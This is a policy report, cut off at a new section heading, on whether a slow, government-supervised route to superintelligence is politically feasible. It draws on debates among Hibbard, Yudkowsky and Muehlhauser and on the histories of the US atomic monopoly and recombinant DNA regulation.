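# Would governments, investors and AI companies accept a slow, government-supervised route to superintelligence?

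## What a supervised project would be, and why people doubt it could happen

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that clearly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, from proving theorems to running a company or designing the next AI. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build it. They are part of "frontier AI", a term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. Since September 2026, the United States government has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI. This report uses the older, narrower meaning except when discussing the government's usage.

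Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), then at Oxford, wrote in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that cheap, generally intelligent machines could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and that economic growth rates might rise by several orders of magnitude. They assumed, without trying to prove it, that such machines would arrive this century. They also thought it plausible that the risk of destruction, up to human extinction, would not be very small.

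The proposal is to build superintelligence slowly, in a supervised project. A project is supervised if a government can inspect the work and delay or stop it. Either a private company or a state laboratory can run such a project, but a state laboratory does not qualify if ministers cannot find out what its engineers are doing.

### Five arrangements, from loose to tight

The loosest arrangement is a voluntary audit. A company lets outsiders test its models or read its safety plans, perhaps through an embedded evaluator, an inspector with ongoing, employee-like access. The audit gives the government no power to stop anything, and the company can end it at any time. Shareholders keep all the profits. Strictly, this is not supervision, but it belongs in the range because a government that wants stronger powers later will need inspectors who have learned from audits what to look for.

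Under licensing, nobody may train or release a model without government approval. A regulator can stop a training run or a launch within its jurisdiction by refusing the licence. If the law covers only release, a company can keep using an unreleased model internally, where the model may already be doing AI research. The company's owners still keep the profits and bear most of the cost of a delay.

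Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes roughly this kind of route, but run privately. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most tasks.) One or more companies would develop AGI within a framework set by a government. They would have shareholders from many countries, stronger corporate governance and less risk of expropriation. The project would need the consent of both company and government, whereas a state-run project needs only the government's. *Open Global Investment Comparisons and Critique* notes that the model, with several companies, is not hugely different from what exists already. The model's critics say that it will not work, that it will do too little if it does, or that it will have bad side effects.

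With part public ownership, the state holds some of a company's shares. Ten per cent of the ordinary shares brings a tenth of the dividends and a tenth of the votes, but that is too few votes to stop anything. To halt the work, the government needs a majority, a special share with a veto, or a separate licensing law. Dividends also make the government more reluctant to slow or stop the work it supervises, because it loses money whenever the work stops.

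A single national project would go much further. The government would put the work into one organisation under its control, as in the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. It could stop any part of that work and would decide whether the gains went to the treasury, citizens or contractors. But this control would not extend to work outside the project. Private companies at home would carry on unless the government closed them by law or nationalised them (took them into government ownership or direct control), and foreign projects would carry on regardless.

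In an international project, several governments own the work jointly, and the voting rules determine what any one of them can block. Proposals often use CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model, but CERN has little profit to divide. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat, which governments founded to establish and own a global satellite communications system, is a better precedent because AGI will probably serve commercial purposes more than military or scientific ones. Members of a similar body could share profits in proportion to their investments.

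The arrangements are ordered from loose to tight by how much control the government has, but tighter control doesn't always cost investors more. A regulator that takes no shares but refuses a licence for a year could cost shareholders more than a government that takes a tenth of the company and lets it keep operating.

### Why nobody would wait

People who doubt that any strict version of this will happen reason roughly as follows.

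1. Automating human work promises enormous wealth.
2. Careful development takes longer than careless development.
3. Whoever waits loses to a rival who does not.
4. So governments, funders and developers will not wait.

The promise of wealth is the least controversial part. It creates commercial pressure to move fast, through expected profits, investors' claims and spending already committed. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, listed people with other motives for wanting faster AI: politicians hoping to gain power by analysing social data, militaries seeking an advantage on the battlefield, and medical researchers trying to cure diseases. He concluded that it would be "impossible to decelerate AI capabilities". Bostrom and colleagues add a motive that a regulator would find very hard to answer. Superintelligence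 might bring medicine that frees people from ageing, so those who care greatly about their own survival, or their family's, may judge any path to it by whether it would arrive in time to save them.

Care takes time because it involves doing safety research and installing and testing control methods. Bostrom and colleagues argue that a race reduces investment in this research, makes developers less willing to accept delays for installation and testing, and discourages control methods that use a lot of computing power or hamper performance. It is harder to say how much time care takes. A company with a lead of six months over its nearest competitor can spend three months on testing and still finish first, but it can't spend three years. Researchers have modelled this trade-off numerically, but the verbal argument doesn't specify the amounts of time involved, which matter a great deal.

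The most important premise is that whoever waits loses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave a drastic version of it in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). AI that does AI research can produce more capable AI, which does the research better, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought it might have a threshold, like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further ones, a single improvement yields about 1,700 in all before the process dies out. At 1.0006, the expected total has no limit. In one of his scenarios, an AI works out protein folding three days before its competitor and reaches molecular nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, six hours before it, a lead long enough to disable the competitor.

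If no such jump occurs, a company that waits loses customers and funding, and a country loses some growth. A company with large debts may not survive these losses, but a state can recover from them. The argument that no government would ever wait depends on losses too drastic for a state to recover from.

Yudkowsky thought the first AI past the threshold had to be "Friendly", his term for AI that reliably protects human interests, because an unfriendly one could wipe out the species, including whoever built it. He therefore did not conclude that people should hurry. This belief ought to slow the race among developers who share it, but it could also make them race faster, since each may think that it is the careful one and that the danger lies in somebody else getting there first.

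The premises also fall short of the conclusion, because they support only the claim that nobody will wait *alone*. A developer might accept a year's delay if a rule imposed the same delay on all its rivals, since that would remove the penalty for waiting. A government can impose such a rule on companies in its own territory but not on those abroad, which is why so much of the dispute concerns foreign rivals.

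Luke Muehlhauser, who in 2012 directed the Singularity Institute, a non-profit working on AI safety, told Hibbard in their dialogue that slowing down would be very difficult but not impossible. One could try to persuade the few researchers who mattered most. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, for example, had left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. Or one could get governments to treat machine superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though Muehlhauser acknowledged that governments that took the technology so seriously might start an arms race.

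### The reply from public alarm

The pessimistic argument leaves out voters, and the reply to it starts with them. As AI visibly succeeds at more things, more people will fear for their jobs, their safety or their children. This fear will become public alarm, meaning widespread worry about AI that shows in polls, votes or political demands. At some point, politicians will gain more by making the companies wait than by letting them go ahead. This could happen even if the pessimistic argument is right about wealth, caution and rivals.

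Hibbard worked out an early form of this idea, though he wanted something different from the public than people now hope for. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people, causing "100% unemployment" just when machines could produce enough to make everyone wealthy. In a workshop paper, *Open Source AI*, he says more bluntly that the wealth would go to the machines' owners, while the vast majority of people would have no way to support themselves.

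Hibbard's remedy was a broad political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines, meaning the rewards they learn from. In reinforcement learning, a program learns whatever behaviour raises a numerical reward, and its designers choose what the reward measures. Hibbard wanted regulation to make the machines value the long-term life satisfaction of all humans, with most weight on the least happy. Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, recast the rule as a bargain in which a mind may have far more than normal human intelligence only if it values the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. This would bar a corporation from building a superintelligent machine whose sole aim was profit.

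Hibbard thought a movement was necessary because, he argued, the popular will determines policy in a democracy only when the public cares about an issue, and otherwise lobbyists usually do. He expected the largest investors in AI to lobby against him. In 2005 these were, by his account, people who wanted an advantage in financial markets and people who wanted machines to replace soldiers. He also expected resistance from the libertarian wing of transhumanism, a movement that wants to improve human beings by technical means.

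None of this involves delaying the technology. Hibbard called a ban on the new technologies "politically impossible" because of the benefits they promised. In 2005 he had already proposed public research money to help regulated projects advance faster than any outlaw ones, with treaties to extend both the rules and the benefits abroad. So he accepted a large part of the pessimistic case. He hoped that the public would steer a technology it could not slow, so anyone who thinks public alarm will delay superintelligence expects more of such a movement than he did.

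Hibbard's papers suggest several things that might set off a political debate about machine intelligence, and a disaster is not among them. In 2005 he predicted that rising productivity and the resulting unemployment would "force machine intelligence into the political discussion". In both 2005 and 2008 he wrote that intelligent weapons "should force a public debate", which reads more like a wish than a forecast. *Open Source AI* gives the fullest account. In it he expected progress to be gradual up to human level, so that people would have plenty of time to get used to lesser machines, such as voice interfaces and household and business robots. That experience would start them thinking about what was coming, and real political debate would follow. By 2012 he was suggesting that a movement might build on existing worries about privacy and about workers whose skills had become obsolete.

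Hibbard's forecast was about familiarity and lost work, and the polls of 2026 offer one way to check it. It depends on the public having enough time to settle on a policy. In *Open Source AI* he allowed for years or even decades between human-level AI and an explosive rise in intelligence, because minds have to learn by dealing with the world. But he had conceded in 2005 that if the interval was very short, those who controlled the machines might control the world before an informed public could agree on what to do. The forecast also depends on democracies being ahead and staying ahead, which he assumed, and he hardly discusses in the papers a powerful rival state that could ignore its own public.

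Muehlhauser had a different doubt. In the dialogue, he questioned whether a better-informed public would decide such complicated matters wisely. He thought history suggested that it would not, and added that experts might do just as badly. Alarm may well lead people to demand action without producing a rule that makes anyone safer.

### How many people have to cooperate

Yudkowsky sorted strategies for avoiding catastrophe by how many people must cooperate. A strategy that one defector or a small group can wreck needs unanimous cooperation, and he called such strategies unworkable. A majority strategy needs most of a legislature, most voters or most countries. He thought these sometimes succeed, given decades of work and some luck, but warned that history books focus on the movements that had an impact and pass over the vast majority that had none. A local strategy needs only one group with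 enough talent, will and money. He wrote that obtaining a hundred million dollars was vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

Under this scheme, speeding up a desirable technology is a local task, slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majority task, and halting one tends to require unanimity. Hibbard's movement plainly needs a majority, and a slow supervised project needs at least that. Yudkowsky held that majority action can work only if no single defector can cause a global catastrophe. He took whether that condition holds to be a fact about AI, which humans cannot decide any more than they can decide the speed of light. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, so he preferred the local route, in which one group has to build a safe AI first.

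Hibbard found this evasive. In *Open Source AI* he asked how anyone would enforce the strict constraints Yudkowsky wanted on AI design "if not by the force of government", and whether the Singularity Institute meant to build an AI that would take control of the world before governments had time to react. The objection is fair, because a private group racing to build a safe superintelligence first is unsupervised, whatever its intentions.

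The two men disagreed about the speed of AI more than about politics. Yudkowsky wrote that it should be possible to switch to a majority strategy if AI made no sharp jumps, and Hibbard admitted that the public would react too late if AI advanced very fast. The sorting does not highlight a middle case, in which only a few parties must all agree. If only a handful of companies in two or three countries can build frontier models, a rule needs the agreement of those few, and inspectors can find them. Cheaper computing would erode that advantage. Yudkowsky counted every increase in available computing power as a net loss because it lowers the sophistication needed to build AI and does nothing to make AI safe.

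### Sudden events and slow ones

Hibbard's triggers work gradually, but political scientists have paid more attention to focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that put a neglected problem on the political agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to a 1984 book by John Kingdon and uses a stricter definition from Thomas Birkland. Under that definition, the event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm, or reveal possible future harm, that could fall on a particular place or community, and policy makers and the public must learn of it at almost the same time.

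The standard example of a disaster leading to legislation is the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. Congress had failed for fourteen years to agree on a law about oil-spill clean-ups. According to Birkland's *After Disaster*, public outrage at the visible damage ended the deadlock. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to less policy change because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised.

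An event can qualify by revealing a *possible* harm, so a startling AI success that injures nobody might count. Slowly rising unemployment would not qualify, because it is what Kingdon calls an indicator, a statistic that documents a change in a problem. Indicators often fail to win attention without some further push. But DeLeo and colleagues point out that indicators that accumulate within months, as case counts did in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, can affect a government much as a sudden shock does, and rapid job losses might do the same.

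Many disasters draw public attention without changing the law. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which single events tended not to open a window for reform, while accumulated experience did. School shootings in the United States get a great deal of political attention but seldom change policy, because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. The window for reform is short in any case. In an older theory by Anthony Downs, public concern rises sharply after an event, then falls as people see what the solutions would cost. With AI, a large part of that cost would be the wealth people had expected from automation. A law can stay in force after the alarm that produced it fades, as the Oil Pollution Act did, but a voluntary pause has no legal force to keep it in place.

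### Four questions for the cases

The dispute between the pessimists and their opponents is hard to settle in the abstract, and actual cases provide more evidence. Four questions are worth asking about each case.

Public alarm about superintelligence achieves little supervision unless some body has the legal or practical power to inspect the work and stop it, and that body may not be the one the public is pressuring.

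Investors who could lose a lot of money from a delay have reason to organise against it, and a government that holds shares in AI companies may side with them.

The premise that whoever waits loses is only a suspicion unless someone can name the rival that could go ahead, and say how far behind it is and whether the same rule could cover it.

How long the alarm lasted also matters, because it has to last at least until a rule is in force. If there is no rule and the companies have only promised to wait, it has to last for the whole wait.

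## Atomic energy, 1942 to 1957: a government monopoly and how it ended

From 1946 to 1954, the United States government owned the material for atomic weapons and every plant that could make it in quantity. No private company could own a power reactor. People who call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI are referring to the start of this arrangement. How the government gained this control, and why it gave up part of it within eight years, is directly relevant to whether it could control superintelligence in the same way.

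### A state project from the start

The Army Corps of Engineers chose three rural sites: Oak Ridge in Tennessee to enrich uranium, Hanford in Washington State to make plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico to design the bombs. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, the government took the land under a 1942 war powers act. Some of the farmers, homesteaders and Native Americans who lived there had 30 days to leave and were paid very little for their homes.

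In late 1942 the bomb was still mostly theory. The historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data (2013), reports that the project's workforce peaked at 125,310 22 months later, and that its contractors made about 610,000 hires over the life of the project.

By the end of 1945, Oak Ridge had cost $1.19 billion, Hanford $390 million and Los Alamos, which designed the weapon, $74 million, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. *Restricted Data* puts their shares at 63, 21 and 4 per cent of a total of about $2 billion. More than four-fifths of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A government that controlled this material therefore controlled the bomb, even if other people knew the physics.

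This project was fully supervised, since the government could have stopped it on any day. It was also a race, because Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union had started their own bomb programmes, although the German and Japanese ones did not get far (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). State ownership gave officials the power to go slowly, but they did not want to during the war.

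### The Act of 1946

Most Americans first heard of the bomb when it destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. The bombing fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event well, since it was sudden and plainly harmful. People reacted with wild hope as well as fear. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) cites a *Newsweek* report about a future with atomic cars and tiny generators to cool people's clothes in summer.

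A year later Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Its five members could hold no other job. The commission took over the Manhattan Project's property and became the owner of all fissile material in the country and of every plant able to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Congress revoked patents on producing the material or using it in weapons, and promised compensation to anyone who lost property or patent rights. Anyone who passed on secret atomic data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

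The Act did allow the commission to license civilian uses, but only after Congress had had a report on the likely social, economic and international effects for ninety days in session. The commission could not license any activity that produced fissile material. A uranium reactor makes plutonium, a fissile material, as it runs, so this restriction shut companies out of nuclear power.

Congress could impose all this with little political difficulty because wartime secrecy had kept the technology out of public debate, so nobody had formed a lobby around it. Taxpayers had also paid for it from the start, and no shareholder had a claim on the results. There was no atomic industry to expropriate either. The companies involved were contractors, and the Act let the commission continue their contracts. The compensation clauses can't have cost much, because so few people owned anything they covered.

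The political fight was over who should run the monopoly. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, conservatives and most Republicans wanted more military oversight, while liberals wanted civilians in charge. Civilian control did not lead to restraint. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the number of atomic bombs in existence rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949.

### The offer to the rest of the world

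Under one clause of the Act, any provision that conflicted with a later international agreement would lapse. When Congress passed the Act, American diplomats were offering to hand most of the technology to an international body.

The American lead in atomic weapons was unlikely to last. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior officials in wartime science, estimated in September 1944 that the United States and Britain would stay ahead for no more than three or four years. Many other officials were far more confident. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium it needed, and one American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

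In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal produced a plan for international control, written mainly by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The committee had first hoped to rely on inspectors but gave up the idea. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains why, using reactors as an example. If a treaty lets nations run reactors for power but forbids them to put the plutonium into bombs, inspectors must work out what each government intends to do with its plutonium, and governments have an incentive to cheat. If only an international agency may mine uranium or run such reactors, a government that opens a mine has visibly broken the rule, whatever it intends.

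The committee also wanted the agency to do research and operate plants. It thought an agency that only policed others would soon fall behind the science, fail to recognise new dangers and attract no good scientists. The agency would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would hold them all if the system collapsed.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch added tough penalties and left mining and refining to private industry. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest he may have left them in private hands to protect business from the new authority. He presented his version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech. Five days after the speech, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with a draft treaty. Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*,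 a press report of the time, gives the treaty's main terms.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | An international authority owns or manages all dangerous activities and licenses the rest | States keep their own materials and plants |
| Inspection | The authority's staff have free access in every country | A committee under the Security Council watches over compliance |
| Penalties | Swift and certain international punishment for illegal bombs, bomb material or plants | Each state passes its own severe penalties within six months |
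| Veto | No state can veto the punishment of a violator | The great powers keep their veto |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up once the control system works | All states destroy them within three months |

Baruch made the veto his main issue. *Time* magazine reported in 1946 that the American press was almost uniformly favourable, but that delegates privately called the veto clause unrealistic. Critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, because the real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was war, and no vote could prevent the other countries from declaring it.

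The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had to disclose anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, since it required the Americans to destroy their bombs before they had any assurance that nobody else was building one. According to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko also told a closed meeting that summer that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated.

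On 31 December 1946, ten of the UN commission's twelve members voted for the American proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Token debate continued into 1948, but according to a US Energy Department history published by OSTI, the plan had effectively failed by early 1947.

### Could it have worked?

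Historians disagree about how likely the Baruch Plan was to succeed. Zaidi and Dafoe think that several causes, each serious, made failure very likely. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to bomb, so the Soviet government would have seen the inspectors as a threat. Stalin had also launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

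Others put more of the blame on the American offer. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal report but immediately rejected Baruch's version. Oppenheimer called that version "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" and thought Washington should have dealt directly with Moscow at the highest level. The historian Shane Maddock argues that Baruch's version was propaganda from the beginning. The historian Vladislav Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

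The evidence about Stalin favours the pessimists. A more generous plan would have shown more clearly who was refusing, but the Soviet government was already building a bomb. Some doubt remains because historians have written much less about the Soviet side than about the American one.

Zaidi and Dafoe recount that many people in the United States and Britain, including several senior American generals, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed threatening to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic plants unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. But voters were tired of war, and officials who overestimated their lead saw no urgency.

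Countries eventually accepted a much weaker system. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects and regulates the world's nuclear industry but does not own it. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an essay about lessons for superintelligence, concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. Partial enforcement also has drawbacks. Summerscales points out that France, India and Pakistan received help with peaceful nuclear technology in this period and later built weapons.

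### Letting companies in

In the United States the monopoly lasted until 1954, and rivalry with other countries was the main reason it ended. Forecasters expected the country to need nuclear power eventually, but not soon. Officials worried that Britain was making progress and that the Soviet Union might reach civilian nuclear power first. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and said that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won. President Eisenhower also wanted to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses while both sides were developing hydrogen bombs. Walker and Wellock judge that Congress ended the monopoly mostly for leadership and prestige, and only partly because of a long-term need for energy.

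In 1953 company representatives told Congress that they could make no progress while the technical data remained secret, and manufacturers hoped to sell reactors abroad. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, private firms could own and run nuclear plants if the AEC granted them a licence. The government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years. According to a legal note on CustomsMobile, when Congress let companies own the fuel too, it declared that this did not reduce the AEC's powers to regulate it.

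Investors were hesitant because nuclear plants would cost much more than coal or oil plants. Participants at a 1957 business symposium saw no prospect of profits for perhaps a decade. The AEC offered free research, subsidies and a seven-year waiver of charges for using fuel. By August 1955, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for reactors, more than the agency had expected. Many Democrats in Congress wanted to go faster, and their 1956 bill to have the government build six pilot plants itself failed narrowly.

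This pressure affected safety decisions, because the 1954 Act had made the AEC responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating it. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced design that engineers had little experience with, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts found too little information to say that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. Before the agency had decided on the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that the companies had already spent eight million dollars and that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. In August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, on condition that the companies answer the safety questions before starting the reactor. One of the three said that waiting for proper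 assurance "might delay a very important program".

The Acheson-Lilienthal committee wanted the supervisor to build reactors so that it would understand them, but it had not dealt with a problem that arose in this case. The AEC understood reactors, but it made worse safety judgements because it also wanted them built. Congressional staff considered giving regulation to a separate agency but advised against it for the time being, mainly because too few qualified people were available to staff one.

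Liability was the next obstacle. Private insurers would cover up to $60 million per reactor, more than any other American industry could get. But the AEC's worst-case study, which it gave to Congress in March 1957, estimated that an accident could kill 3,000 people and cause $7 billion in damage, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The utility Consolidated Edison said it would finish its plant near New York but would not load the fuel until somebody solved the insurance problem. General Electric threatened to stop work on a reactor it was already building.

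Congress gave way that summer and passed the Price-Anderson Act. The government added $500 million of cover to the insurers' $60 million, and the law capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million, which was 8 per cent of the worst-case damage. Victims would depend on Congress for anything more. Senator Clinton Anderson had picked the $500 million figure more or less arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a blank cheque. He also used the bill to push through safety reforms that the AEC disliked, including public hearings on every reactor application and publication of the expert panel's reports.

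Rivalry thus led the government to open its monopoly to private companies, and commercial pressure set many of the terms on which they entered. In 1954 the government was keener on nuclear power than most investors. Once it depended on private firms to build the reactors, the firms' reluctance gave them bargaining power. Public alarm had little influence. The few polls of the time showed strong support for nuclear power, and widespread worry about radiation came only in the late 1950s, with the dispute over fallout from bomb tests.

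### How far the comparison with AI holds

The atomic monopoly depended on material that was hard to make. Soviet agents obtained secrets from inside the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translated American primer on the bomb. Yet in 1946 Soviet engineers were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. A trained AI model is software, so anyone who steals a copy and has enough computers can run it without repeating the work that produced it.

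The closest equivalent to Oak Ridge is a large data centre, which a government can find and license. But the same machines can be used to train a dangerous model or to answer ordinary customers' questions, so inspectors would have to find out what the work was for. Acheson and Lilienthal's committee considered that task hopeless for atomic energy. Rules that rely on scarce chips could also fail if chips become plentiful. By the 1950s prospectors had found so much uranium that owning all the mines was no longer a workable plan.

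Ownership is an even bigger difference. In 1946 the government already had the plants, and almost nobody had to sell. Private companies now lead AI development, and investors value the largest at trillions of dollars. Compensating their owners on the terms of the 1946 Act would be enormously expensive, and the owners have strong reasons to fight a takeover in Congress and the courts. In 1957 a few firms with hardly any reactors in operation won a large concession by threatening to stop work, and AI companies have far more bargaining power than those firms had. Licensing AI companies would avoid the cost of buying them, but they would still oppose it.

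In 1946 the bomb was the only proven use of atomic energy, and keeping companies out deprived nobody of existing income. AI already has paying customers in many industries, so a delay would hurt businesses and users immediately. The military incentives also differ. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, while AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. A government leading in AI would therefore find it harder to decide that it had enough.

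Zaidi and Dafoe also think that today's great powers know more about each other and have less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1946, which should make an agreement easier. But the negotiators of 1946 had all seen what the bomb did to two cities. The dangers of AI are harder to picture, and governments may have to decide on controls before a comparable disaster has happened.

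## Recombinant DNA and cloning: what happened when scientific successes alarmed the public

In the 1970s, and again in 1997, people demanded controls on biology after successful experiments that had injured nobody. These are the closest precedents for the possibility that AI's capabilities will alarm people before any disaster.

### A technique that worried its inventors

To make recombinant DNA, scientists join pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually splice a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the foreign gene whenever it divides and may also make the protein the gene codes for. According to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), Peter Lobban, a graduate student at Stanford University, proposed in 1969 that bacteria could manufacture human hormones this way.

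In 1971 Janet Mertz, who worked in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into the bacterium *E. coli*, which no one had yet done. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, raised the first serious objection. He feared for public health because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut. Berg could not say for certain that his staff were safe, and he postponed the experiment.

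In 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) went ahead with other genes. They and John Morrow, one of Berg's students, got bacteria to copy frog DNA. The result both excited and frightened people. In May 1974 the *New York Times* wrote about bacteria that might produce large supplies of insulin for diabetics, and a Stanford official who read the article persuaded Cohen to seek a patent. In July, Cohen and Boyer joined Berg and eight others in asking for a pause.

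In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

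Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause was easy to keep because only a few groups were ready to do such experiments, and some of the people best placed to break it had signed the letter. The NIH funded the vast majority of the work, so a scientist who defied the leaders of the field risked future grants. No company sold anything made with the technique. The pause also covered a narrow set of experiments, and the meeting to reconsider it was only seven months away. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they have no dominant public funder and already earn billions from the work they would have to stop.

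### Asilomar and the guidelines of 1976

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with some lawyers and 16 journalists. David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), opened the meeting by excluding military uses and the genetic engineering of humans from the agenda. Yi describes this as part of the scientists' effort to limit the discussion to technical risks.

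The organisers set out the result in Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Most research would resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. These ranged from a laboratory coat and a ban on eating at the bench for the safest experiments to air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air for the most dangerous. Scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. They would still put off some work, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs. The participants wanted to start with strict standards and revise them as they learned more.

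The scientists left thinking they had reassured the public. But according to Time's *Doomsday*, newspapers that had paid little attention to recombinant DNA until then began running scare headlines. So most people heard about the danger from the scientists who were trying to contain it, more than a year after the experiments that had prompted the concern.

The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They defined four grades of laboratory, from P1 for ordinary good practice to P4 for the most dangerous known germs, and three grades of weakened bacteria. Only one in 100 million bacteria of the middle grade should survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants, but it had no such power over private companies.

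Donald Fredrickson, the agency's director, knew that critics might sue him for issuing the guidelines before finishing an environmental assessment. He went ahead because the agreements made at Asilomar were "losing their hold on the scientists", as he recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. Voluntary restraint was weakening after less than two years, before any product had reached the market.

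### A city council stops the work

Also in June 1976, a Boston weekly ran a cover story about a P3 laboratory that Harvard planned to build in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had quarrelled with Harvard for years. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) explains that he and his allies turned a question of research policy into one of public health in a crowded city. This allowed the city council to act without waiting for the federal government, because Massachusetts cities could prohibit anything they judged injurious to health.

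On 7 July the Cambridge council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. Later accounts describe it as a halt to all recombinant DNA research in the city, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments. The narrower version is more likely, because the city asked its new review board to consider P3 research specifically. The board's members were residents, including a nurse, physicians, clerical workers and a former mayor.

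The council later extended the moratorium by four months. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards, including health monitoring of laboratory workers. In February the council made this law and prohibited P4 work. Vellucci's amendment to ban all recombinant DNA research failed, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

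Rivals did go ahead while Harvard biologists waited for their laboratory and had to borrow bench space at MIT or further away. According to Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* (1978), a group at the University of California made a discovery in the spring of 1977 that members of one Harvard laboratory said they could have pursued themselves. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who was trying to clone the insulin gene, took his experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory. The scientists lost time and perhaps some credit, but their university survived and their field kept growing. The pessimists were right in this case that whoever waits loses, but the loss was small enough that a city could impose it.

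### Why Congress passed nothing

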